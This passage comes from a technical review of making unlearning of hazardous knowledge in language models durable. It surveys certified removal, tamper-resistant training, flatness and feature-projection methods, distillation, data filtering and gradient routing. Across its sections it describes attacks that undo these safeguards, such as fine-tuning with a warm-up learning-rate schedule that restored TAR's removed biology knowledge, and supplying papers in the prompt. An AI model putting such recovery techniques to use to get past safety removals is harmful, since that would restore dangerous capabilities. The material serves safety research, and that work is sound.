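Huang and colleagues add a limit on how much each step may change the model's outputs on the remaining data. For a small step δ, that change is roughly ½δᵀHδ, where H is the curvature on the remaining data, so the best step is proportional to H⁻¹g instead of the gradient g. In the two-weight example, the exploit weight would move a hundred times as far as the memory weight for the same gradient. The limit applies to changes from the current model, so it does not tie the model to a version from before the removal, but the replay term could still revive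 removed knowledge.

The theory assumes that the loss is convex near the solution, that the forget set was part of the recorded training data, and that a small store of examples can stand in for everything else the model learned. It also assumes that each intermediate model is the best possible fit to the remaining data plus the current request's data, with no example given negative weight. The update itself would work on a language model, but these assumptions fit one poorly. A few stored examples cannot represent its original training text, and its hazardous knowledge does not come from a known list of documents. If gradient ascent runs too long, the intermediate models also stop meeting the assumption about how they fit the data.

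### A guarantee, and what it costs

Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, aim for a guarantee. Let w be the published model and w′ the model that the company would have published had it never learned the deleted tasks, both with random noise added. A removal is certified if, for every set O of possible weights,

$$\Pr(w \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr(w' \in O) + \delta$$

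and the same holds with w and w′ swapped. Small ε and δ make the two models nearly impossible to tell apart. Further training cannot undo this unless it uses the deleted data, because the same training applied to both models leaves them just as hard to distinguish. A certified model would therefore pass the relearning tests that RMU and NPO fail.

Their anti-forgetting method is EWC with equally stiff springs, attached to the previous model after any removal. They split the total error into a part from continual learning and a part from imperfect removal. If the company simply lets an old task fade, its remaining influence on the weights is at most

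$$\frac{L}{\lambda}\,\rho^{k}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lambda}{\mu + \lambda}$$

where k is the number of retained tasks learned since, L is the steepest slope of the loss and μ its lowest curvature. With μ = 1 and weak springs (λ = 1), the limit is L at first and about 0.001L after ten more tasks. With stiff springs (λ = 9), it starts at only 0.11L, because the model learned less from the task, but it is still 0.039L after ten. Stronger protection against forgetting thus makes recent material easier to remove and old material harder. These are upper limits, so they show how bad the conflict could get, not that it must occur.

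Waiting for a task to fade also loses other old knowledge. Hu and colleagues therefore store the change each task made and an estimate of the curvature, and use them to calculate and correct for a deleted task's effect on everything learned after it. In a test on 30 image tasks from CIFAR-100, the distance from a properly retrained model was 0.084 with fading alone and 0.009 with the correction. The correction took 269 seconds, compared with 951 for retraining. The final error was about twice as large when deletion requests went back to tasks from before the previous removal as when each request covered only tasks learned since then.

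The certificate applies to the published model. In the simplest version, the company keeps training an internal copy without the noise. That copy may still contain the deleted data, and an engineer might later pick it as a reference. Hu and colleagues also give a stricter version that covers the internal copy.

None of this carries over easily to large language models. The proofs assume that the weights stay within a fixed distance of where they started and that training finds the exact minimum for every task. They allow a non-convex loss, but then μ can be negative, which makes the limit on a task's influence grow instead of shrink. With μ = −0.5 and λ = 1, the limit doubles with every new task. The noise is also a problem because its effect on the error bound grows with the square root of the number of weights. The experiment trained about 420,000 weights on top of a ready-made image network.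 For a model with 8 billion weights, that factor would be about 140 times larger.

Even if someone solved these problems, the guarantee would cover only tasks learned after the starting point. A language model gets most of its hazardous knowledge from its original training, which is the starting point in this theory.

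## Can a removal be made to last?

Nobody can yet certify that knowledge removed from a large language model will stay removed after later training. Some researchers have tried to make removals resist particular kinds of training, and others have attacked the resulting models to see how long the removals last.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a model against simulated attackers. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), starts with an ordinary removal similar to RMU. It then repeats one step 750 times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might, measures how much the attack achieved, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective is

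$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{TR}\, \mathbb{E}_{attack}\left[ \mathcal{L}_{TR}(attack(\theta)) \right] + \lambda_{retain}\, \mathcal{L}_{retain}(\theta)$$

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack. Differentiating through all 64 steps is impractical, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. The retain penalty combines ordinary training with state matching.

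Tamirisa and colleagues found that an L_TR that rewards entropy, meaning uncertainty about the next token, worked better than one that reverses the sign of the attacker's loss. Rewarding entropy eventually blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish. With the reversed loss, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, but the loss was low again later in the attack.

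They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them 500 steps long. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2% on WMDP biology and 28.6% on cybersecurity. The RMU model averaged 64.9% and 42.2%, not far below the original model's 70.5% and 46.4%. TAR also lowered the model's average score on unrelated MMLU subjects by 10.6 points. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

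Averaging over attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the TAR paper's attacks on its released biology model, five times each with different random seeds. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed and that the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%. RepNoise, a defence that pushes hidden states for harmful questions towards noise, also failed when the team shuffled the attacker's training data.

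They also investigated why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first steps of fine-tuning produced enormous gradients, and they suspect that the resulting updates wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. Attacks that started with a tiny step size, increased it over the first hundred steps and then reduced it consistently recovered the knowledge. So the released model mostly obstructed the start of an attack, which is the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen entropy to avoid. Training on TAR's own retain set also restored most of the biology score.

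The MMLU figures understate the side effects. The model's score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K maths problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. It often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It also refused fewer harmful requests, and the share it answered in one set rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, possibly because the hardening had made it forget its refusal training.

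The revised TAR paper cites this re-evaluation and is the closest thing to a reply. Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but in the revision they claim hundreds. They also concede weaknesses against unfamiliar learning rates and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. They expect to patch such gaps by adding the missing attacks to the training. That may work, but only against attacks that somebody has thought of. Qi and colleagues would prefer claims like the rating on a certain kind of safe, which certifies that it withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

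### Looking for flat ground

Simulating whole attacks is expensive. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the attack with a single worst-case nudge δ to the weights, no longer than ρ:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{forget}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{retain}(\theta)$$

The worst nudge is roughly a step of length ρ along the gradient of the forget loss, so finding it requires computing only one extra gradient per update. This method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models generalise. It steers training towards flat regions, where a small change in the weights changes the loss very little. Suppose two removals both reach the lowest possible forget loss, but the loss has a curvature of 100 around one and 1 around the other. Moving the weights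 by 0.1 raises the forget loss by 0.5 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

Fan and colleagues had found that 20 to 60 texts from the forget set were enough to undo NPO on Zephyr-7B. They report that SAM consistently improved resistance on WMDP and on MUSE, a test of removing copyrighted text, and also helped against jailbreaks. Tian and Zhou's *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* uses a related idea but perturbs only the attention heads that matter most for hazardous text. Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), also from 2025, targets accidental relearning instead. It penalises the gradients that ordinary fine-tuning tasks would produce, so that later training on such tasks changes the model less.

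SAM's ρ is small, and an attacker can keep training. Later tests have been less favourable than the first. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts. Flatness alone evidently does not stop this attack. After retraining, NPO models scored 57.1% on cybersecurity without SAM and 57.7% with it, which is the original model's level. On biology, SAM lowered the score from 66.7% to 61.9%, but the original model scored only 64.0%.

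### Leaving shared features alone

Other researchers have tried to change the part of the computation that retraining is least likely to repair. Forget-retain pruning does this by choosing weights. Sondej and Yang (2025) choose features instead in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They believe ordinary unlearning fails because it damages features that a hazardous fact shares with thousands of harmless texts. An attacker's data also contains those features, so training on it repairs them and the fact comes back.

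They illustrate this with a harmless fact. In a small Llama model, an update that made the model forget that Paris is the capital of France also pushed it 84% as strongly towards forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The model does mostly the same computation to recall either fact.

For one example, the update to a layer is the product of two lists of numbers, the activations a that enter the layer and the gradient g at its output. CIR removes the shared features from both before multiplying them:

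$$\Delta W = -\eta\, (P_g\, g)(P_a\, a)^\top$$

To find the shared features, it computes the average activation over the forget texts and the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. The projection P_a removes the average and the first 24 components from the activations, and P_g removes the average and the first 36 components from the gradients. Suppose a is (3, 1), where the first number stands for "a question about a capital" and the second for "France". An ordinary update changes the weights attached to the first number three times as much as those attached to the second. After the projection, a is (0, 1), so only the weights that deal with France change.

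A-GEM also projects away conflicts, but from the finished update. Sondej and Yang tried filtering individual weights in the finished update and found that much of the damage remained, because it runs along whole rows and columns. In their example, harm to the Madrid fact was 33% of the useful effect when they filtered single weights and 5% when they filtered rows and columns.

They combined CIR with a loss that makes the output of each MLP, the part of a language model's layer that seems to store most facts, as unlike its original output as possible. On Llama-3.1-8B, they stopped CIR as soon as its loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%, but allowed a rise of 3% for the rival methods. They report that accuracy after retraining fell 80 times as much with CIR as with the best rival on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. Accuracy on the biology questions can fall by only about 40 points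 before it reaches the level of guessing, so the ratio of 80 mainly reflects how little the best rival lowered it, which was by half a point or less. CIR is fast, though, taking less than three seconds of GPU time per fact.

A less publicised result from Sondej and Yang may matter more for the conflict between remembering and forgetting. They followed 50 removals and recorded the accuracy each had reached when the loss on the retain set first rose by 0.1%. Retraining never raised accuracy above that level. The forgetting that happened before measurable damage lasted, but much of the later forgetting was reversed. All 50 runs used variants of CIR on the cybersecurity questions, so the pattern may not hold for other methods. But it fits what Fazel and colleagues saw in knowledge graphs, where removals also lasted better when a retain penalty protected harmless abilities.

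### Large changes that snap back

Xiao and colleagues measured this process inside a model. They found the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on hazardous text and tracked each one through unlearning and retraining. A few dominant components carried most of the variation. Unlearning changed these the most, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. Minor components, which differ more from one text to the next, changed less but kept more of the change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive

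$$\text{share recovered} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

for component k, where σ_k² is its variance, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If the exponent is 3 for a dominant component, retraining recovers 95% of the change. A component with a hundredth of the variance recovers 3%. The two-weight example behaved similarly, with rehearsal pulling back the memory weight and leaving the exploit weight almost alone.

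Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), deletes the average and the dominant components from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss. The table shows the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer, before and after retraining on other facts from the same subject. The last column comes from the cybersecurity removals.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | MMLU |
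|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% | 49.3% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 60.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 65.3% |
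| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7% |

Most of the drop in the score after retraining comes from CIR. MCU alone lowers that score by only one to four points, probably because the weight updates still pass through the shared features that CIR filters out. MCU helps more when added to CIR. Adding SAM to CIR has mixed effects. With MLP breaking, it beats MCU on cybersecurity but leaves the biology score after retraining slightly higher than CIR alone does. In the best rows, accuracy after retraining is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU has barely changed. No other method in this report's earlier tests came close to that combination on hazardous knowledge.

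The dominant components do seem to be responsible. When Xiao and colleagues deleted 32 middle-ranking components instead, the cybersecurity score after retraining was 36.9%, and with 32 random directions it was 37.6%, much the same as with CIR alone. Adding MCU to CIR also reduced recovery on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The combination resisted an attacker who had the original model and trained the unlearned one to reproduce its activations, and the cybersecurity score after that attack was 28.7%.

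However, Deeb and Roger's test can miss knowledge that a method hides separately for each fact, and CIR and MCU are designed to avoid shared features. A harder test would be to train the model on the tested facts themselves and compare it with a model that was never taught them.

The results do show that training on neighbouring facts no longer brings the knowledge back. This helps the company with the coding assistant, because its monthly updates are more likely to contain neighbouring material than the removed facts. But someone who holds the weights has other ways to try to recover the knowledge. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test for open-weight models, since users can manipulate prompts or internal states with much less effort. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

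Both methods also need a list of facts to remove. The experiments removed the answers to a couple of hundred questions per subject, using three short sentences for each, and Sondej and Yang expect real protection to require orders of magnitude more. Compiling and sharing such a list would itself be a security risk. Forgetting also may not carry over between languages. The update that removed "Paris" in English had 54% as much effect on the same sentence in German, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. Where attack and defence rely on the same knowledge, CIR has no specific feature to target unless the developer built the model with separable parts.

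### Copying the answers into new weights

The methods described so far all modify the original weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether this is why removals don't last. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They wanted to make the bilingual model forget Korean, and used the English-only model as the ideal to compare it with.

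They trained the bilingual model to give the same output probabilities as the English-only one, on both English and Korean text, until almost no difference remained. Judged by its outputs, the model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained it on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. They also trained a randomly initialised model to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

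This evidence is unusually clean because the comparison includes a model that never had the knowledge. General language ability cannot explain the fast relearning, since all the models had similar English. The difference was in their starting weights. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers even when one still contains a lot of knowledge that the other lacks.

A developer has no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They suppressed the unwanted ability with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model maximally uncertain on the forget set, and then trained a randomly initialised student on the teacher's outputs. Developers already use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper models. The students relearned the unwanted ability far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as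 slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. The student is trained only on the teacher's output probabilities, so it can't learn knowledge that never affects them.

The quality of the student depends on the quality of the teacher, though. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the additions and subtractions, while the uncertainty method's teacher solved 1.3% and 80%. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well than the uncertainty method's student.

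### Paying for durability with compute

Training a student from nothing is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a compromise called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs), which damages the unlearned weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{student} = (1 - \alpha)\, \theta_{unlearned} + \alpha \beta N$$

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. With α = 0.6, a weight of 2 shrinks to 0.8 before the noise is added. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the retain set. At α = 0 the weights are unchanged, while α = 1 and β = 1 give a completely random start.

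A larger α made relearning slower and the repair longer. In the language test, durability rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped. In arithmetic, the benefit became meaningful only from about α = 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute, which is still a lot for a large model. The bigger saving is in labels, because UNDO needed them for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a developer to sort all of it.

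SAM and RepNoise deteriorated badly in the same experiments when the attacks ran to 500 steps. The advantage was less clear on WMDP. Lee and colleagues shrank the weights of Gemma-2-2B by a quarter, without adding noise, and distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of its original training data. The model resisted relearning better in both biology and cybersecurity, but it lost 4.88 points on MMLU on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. They attribute the weaker result to the short distillation. This is plausible, but the best results still come from very small models, and Korean is much easier to separate from English than knowledge of cyberattacks is from knowledge of programming.

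Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, spread the damage over the whole removal. At every step, their method for image models shrinks the weights slightly, adds noise, and trains on the retain set while raising the loss on the forget set. They also propose a measure of durability, which adds up how far the forget loss stays above its lowest possible value during relearning:

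$$\sum_{t=0}^{K} \left[ \mathcal{L}_{forget}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_{forget}^{min} \right]$$

This records the whole course of relearning instead of a single score at the end. But as in other relearning tests, a badly broken model can score well.

### Protecting behaviour without protecting weights

Distillation is an anti-forgetting method that matches outputs, as a retain penalty does, with the unlearned model as the reference. But it does not tie the new model to the old weights, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this is why the removal lasts.

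EWC cannot make that exchange, because it protects behaviour by protecting weights. Saving its reference weights after the removal, which seemed safe in the two-weight example, solves only part of the problem. If the removal only suppressed the knowledge, the unlearned model's weights still contain it, and EWC would keep them close to their current values. The version of LwF that matches hidden states carries a similar risk, since hidden states can contain knowledge that the answers do not show. Matching final outputs, as DER does with its stored logits, should pass on much less of the knowledge, provided that the logits come from the unlearned model. Nobody has compared these methods on a distilled student, so this ranking is an inference from how they work.

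The company with the coding assistant could therefore unlearn first, distil the unlearned model into a student with fresh weights, and use that student as the reference for its monthly updates. Replay would then revive little old knowledge, although new code could still teach the model about attacks. A student copies only the behaviour that its training text brings out in the teacher, so the company would need to include harmful prompts in the distillation data for the student to learn to refuse them. Lee and colleagues did not test refusals.

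## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of the shared weights from the start?

Removal is hard largely because a trained model stores dangerous knowledge in weights it also needs for harmless work, and anti-forgetting methods protect whatever those weights hold. If this sharing is the cause, the two aims should conflict less in a model whose shared weights never held the knowledge. Researchers have tried to build such models either by leaving dangerous text out of the training data or by confining what the model learns from it to weights they can delete afterwards.

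### Leaving the text out

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch after filtering out biology text related to weapons. Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a large model would take a lot of computing, so they began with a simple word search. They had a language model compile a list of about 6,000 terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about nine tenths of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the rest and let through harmless pages, such as advice on covering a cough. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

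Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens of better and more specialised text. A baseline model trained on the unfiltered text. The "strong" filter dropped every document the word search had caught, without using the classifier, which removed 8.4% of the general documents and 9.4% of the specialised ones. The "weak" filter used the classifier on the specialised text and dropped 5.0% of it.

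With either filter, the models scored close to chance on text-completion versions of WMDP biology questions. General ability hardly changed, although O'Brien and colleagues report a slight fall in MMLU with the strong filter. The baseline also had limited knowledge, since they trained it only until it reached 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology test.

A filtered model was never taught the dangerous material, so whatever it gains from further training is new learning. Most relearning tests lacked such a model. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, across 10,000 steps. Its scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered baseline. They also tested the baseline with circuit breaking added, a method that scrambles a model's internal states when the target subject comes up. That model returned to the baseline's level after a small part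 of the same training.

They also repeated the training with WikiText in place of the biology papers. The filtered models' WMDP scores did not change, while the circuit-breaking model quickly regained its dangerous knowledge. This is the best evidence that training on harmless data does not give a model dangerous knowledge it never learned, though WikiText is very different from biology text and they did not try harmless biology papers.

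### The price of learning it anyway

Ten thousand steps of training may be a weak barrier, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such attack at about 50 dollars. The attacker also needs the data, which may be the bigger obstacle. WMDP was expensive to build, and a collection of truly dangerous papers would be harder to assemble.

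Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of language. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and excluded all viral proteins from the training data. Filtering hurt the larger models more. At 3 billion weights, it clearly weakened predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins, mostly in one family, the retroviruses, but left predictions for other proteins unchanged. Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences restored the lost performance. Even the most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost at most 79 dollars.

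These were specialised models and the attacker had exactly the right data, so the price may differ for a large language model. But the result also applies to unlearning. Perfect removal would leave a model as easy to teach as one that never knew the subject, and that may be quite easy.

An attacker can also skip the training and put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's abstract. The filtered models were close to guessing without the abstract but did nearly as well as the baseline with it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. This weakness could be useful on a hosted service, where a developer could give approved users a database of the missing material and withhold it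 from everyone else.

Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic. They suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime needs no special knowledge. A company that filters its data therefore still has to teach its model to refuse and protect those refusals.

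### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard a whole article, even if only two of its sentences are dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. One version of the method, loss masking, leaves those tokens in the input but does not train the model to predict them. The other, removal, replaces them with a blank marker, so the model does not see them at all.

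The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For the same damage to medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering did. The two methods differ greatly when compared by training compute. An unfiltered model needed one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal, and about one-thirtieth to match the largest model trained with document filtering. The difference is much smaller on two medical exams, where models with either kind of filtering scored around chance.

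Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text an attacker needs to bring each model up to the unfiltered model's level. At the largest size, the attacker needed 13 times as many tokens against token removal as against RMU, 3 times as many against loss masking, and only 1.5 times as many against document filtering. That last result is much weaker than the one from O'Brien and colleagues, perhaps because the filters differed in strictness. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed medical text against text removed by mistake.

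Filtering may leave a model too ignorant of a subject to tell which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The token-filtered model may have learned to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. That would work if a developer wanted to refuse all medical questions, but the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily permit some medical questions and forbid others.

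### Giving dangerous text its own weights

Filtering throws the dangerous text away, along with any good use for it. Gradient routing keeps the text but controls which weights learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In simplified form, the update to weight i on text x is

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

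where η is the step size. With every m_i at 1, this is ordinary training. In the model with an exploit weight and a memory weight, suppose a text about exploits produces a gradient of (−1, −1). Ordinary training would raise both weights. With a mask of (1, 0), only the exploit weight rises. The memory weight still helps the model to predict the text, but it learns nothing from it.

Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge of a subject by first adding new neurons to some of the model's layers. They then train the model from scratch. On text about the subject, they reduce or even reverse learning in the original part of those layers, so that most of the learning happens in the new neurons. Finally, they delete the new neurons and train the model briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

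Deleting the part of a model set aside for dangerous knowledge can also do considerable damage to its other abilities. Researchers tested a version of this approach on a model with 700 million weights, routing twenty words such as "virus" and "genome" to a small designated region. Deleting the region raised the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. After a short repair and retraining on two hazardous documents, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on the hazardous text and 0.03 above it on the ordinary text. The removal was then selective, but retraining on two documents is a very mild attempt to recover the knowledge.

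Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking (SGTM) at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the dangerous subject and sort the training text by how sure a classifier is about it:

| Training text | Making the prediction | Learning from it |
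|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous | All weights take part | Only the reserved weights change |
| Clearly harmless | The reserved weights are switched off | Only the shared weights change |
| Uncertain | All weights take part | All weights change |

The second row teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets them to zero.

They tested this on English Wikipedia with a model with 254 million weights, treating biology as the dangerous subject. They then trained the finished model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps and 92 million biology tokens, compared with 50 steps and 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps. SGTM resisted relearning as well as this strict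 filter did, and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

Part of that resistance came from the SGTM model being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with equally weak filtered models, the later part of its relearning looked like that of a model trained with a looser filter, which removed only the biology articles.

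### Modules that switch off

A developer might want one model that knows virology for a vetted laboratory and another that does not for the public. With filtering, this takes two training runs. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get both from one run with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Beside the main block of neurons in each layer, they add a small module for each dangerous subject. The layer's output is

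$$h_{out} = E_{core}(h_{in}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{in})$$

where E_i is the module for subject i and m_i is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. On cybersecurity text, the cybersecurity module is on and always learns. On general text the main block learns, and a random module sometimes joins in, so that the model gets used to working with modules on or off.

In GRAM, the developer chooses the probability that a batch of dangerous text also updates the shared weights. A lower probability isolates the dangerous knowledge better but makes the module less capable. Roland and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their most realistic experiment, so about half of the dangerous batches also changed the shared weights. GRAM therefore only approximates the ideal of keeping dangerous knowledge out of the shared weights entirely.

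Their fullest published figures come from a small model, trained on children's stories, from which four topics, such as alien encounters, could be removed. A score of 0.77 means the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model did after 77% of its training. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about the forget set. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on for each topic on top of a filtered model.

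| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column, while a little further training reversed almost all of MaxEnt's effect. Even the models trained on filtered data scored 0.78 on topics absent from that data, because stories about aliens use much the same language as other stories.

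The realistic experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The pattern was the same, and LoRA did about as well as GRAM on general text too. GRAM was better than LoRA when several modules were on at once, so its four modules, each on or off, give sixteen usable versions of the model. GRAM used no more training compute than one ordinary run, whereas filtering used five times as much to produce five versions.

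The relearning test was mild because the attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 92 million in the Wikipedia test. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data would recover some of the knowledge.

They also trained models of up to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject. But Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at that subject than the smaller ones. A developer trying to keep a model below a fixed level of danger would care about this absolute performance.

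Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so, according to its article *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Roland and colleagues expect that putting it into production would take considerable engineering.

### Mistakes in the labels

All of these methods depend on recognising dangerous text. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the filter from O'Brien and colleagues was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. A less strict filter would flag less harmless text but miss more of the hazardous documents.

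Separation works better than filtering when some of the dangerous text is unlabelled. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. Cloud and colleagues call the reason absorption. Training on the labelled examples builds features for the subject in the designated weights. Those features also respond to unlabelled text on the same subject and help predict it, so the shared weights have a smaller error to learn from.

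Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted knowledge still reaches the shared weights. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model retained about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leak of about 0.7%. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest they tested had only 64 million weights.

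In both tests the researchers hid labels at random, but a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. It might miss every exploit in an ordinary-looking code repository, leaving the model few labelled examples from which to build the right features. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring because its labels came from a real classifier.

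### Knowledge with two uses

Even with better labels, it would be unclear how to handle an explanation of buffer overflows, a common programming error that attackers exploit and defenders fix. In the two-weight model, routing can keep exploit text from training the memory weight, but ordinary programming text must still train it. If an attack depends mostly on understanding memory, deleting the exploit weight leaves most of the ability. Cloud and colleagues make the same point about biology, where a model might learn enough from general sources to build a weapon. They think routing could achieve a better trade-off than filtering, but acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it.

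The cybersecurity results from GRAM provide little evidence on this question. The cybersecurity module trained on academic papers about security, networks and operating systems, while ordinary code stayed in the general data. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such papers, but a model that predicts them badly might still write a working exploit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive and defensive hacking as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

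Separation also requires a developer to choose the dangerous subjects before training begins. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, postpone part of that choice. They trained a model on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of removable neurons, so that they could delete any article later. When they deleted an article, facts found only in it mostly disappeared, while facts repeated elsewhere survived in the shared neurons. This suits a copyright complaint but is less useful against dangerous knowledge, which several articles may well repeat.

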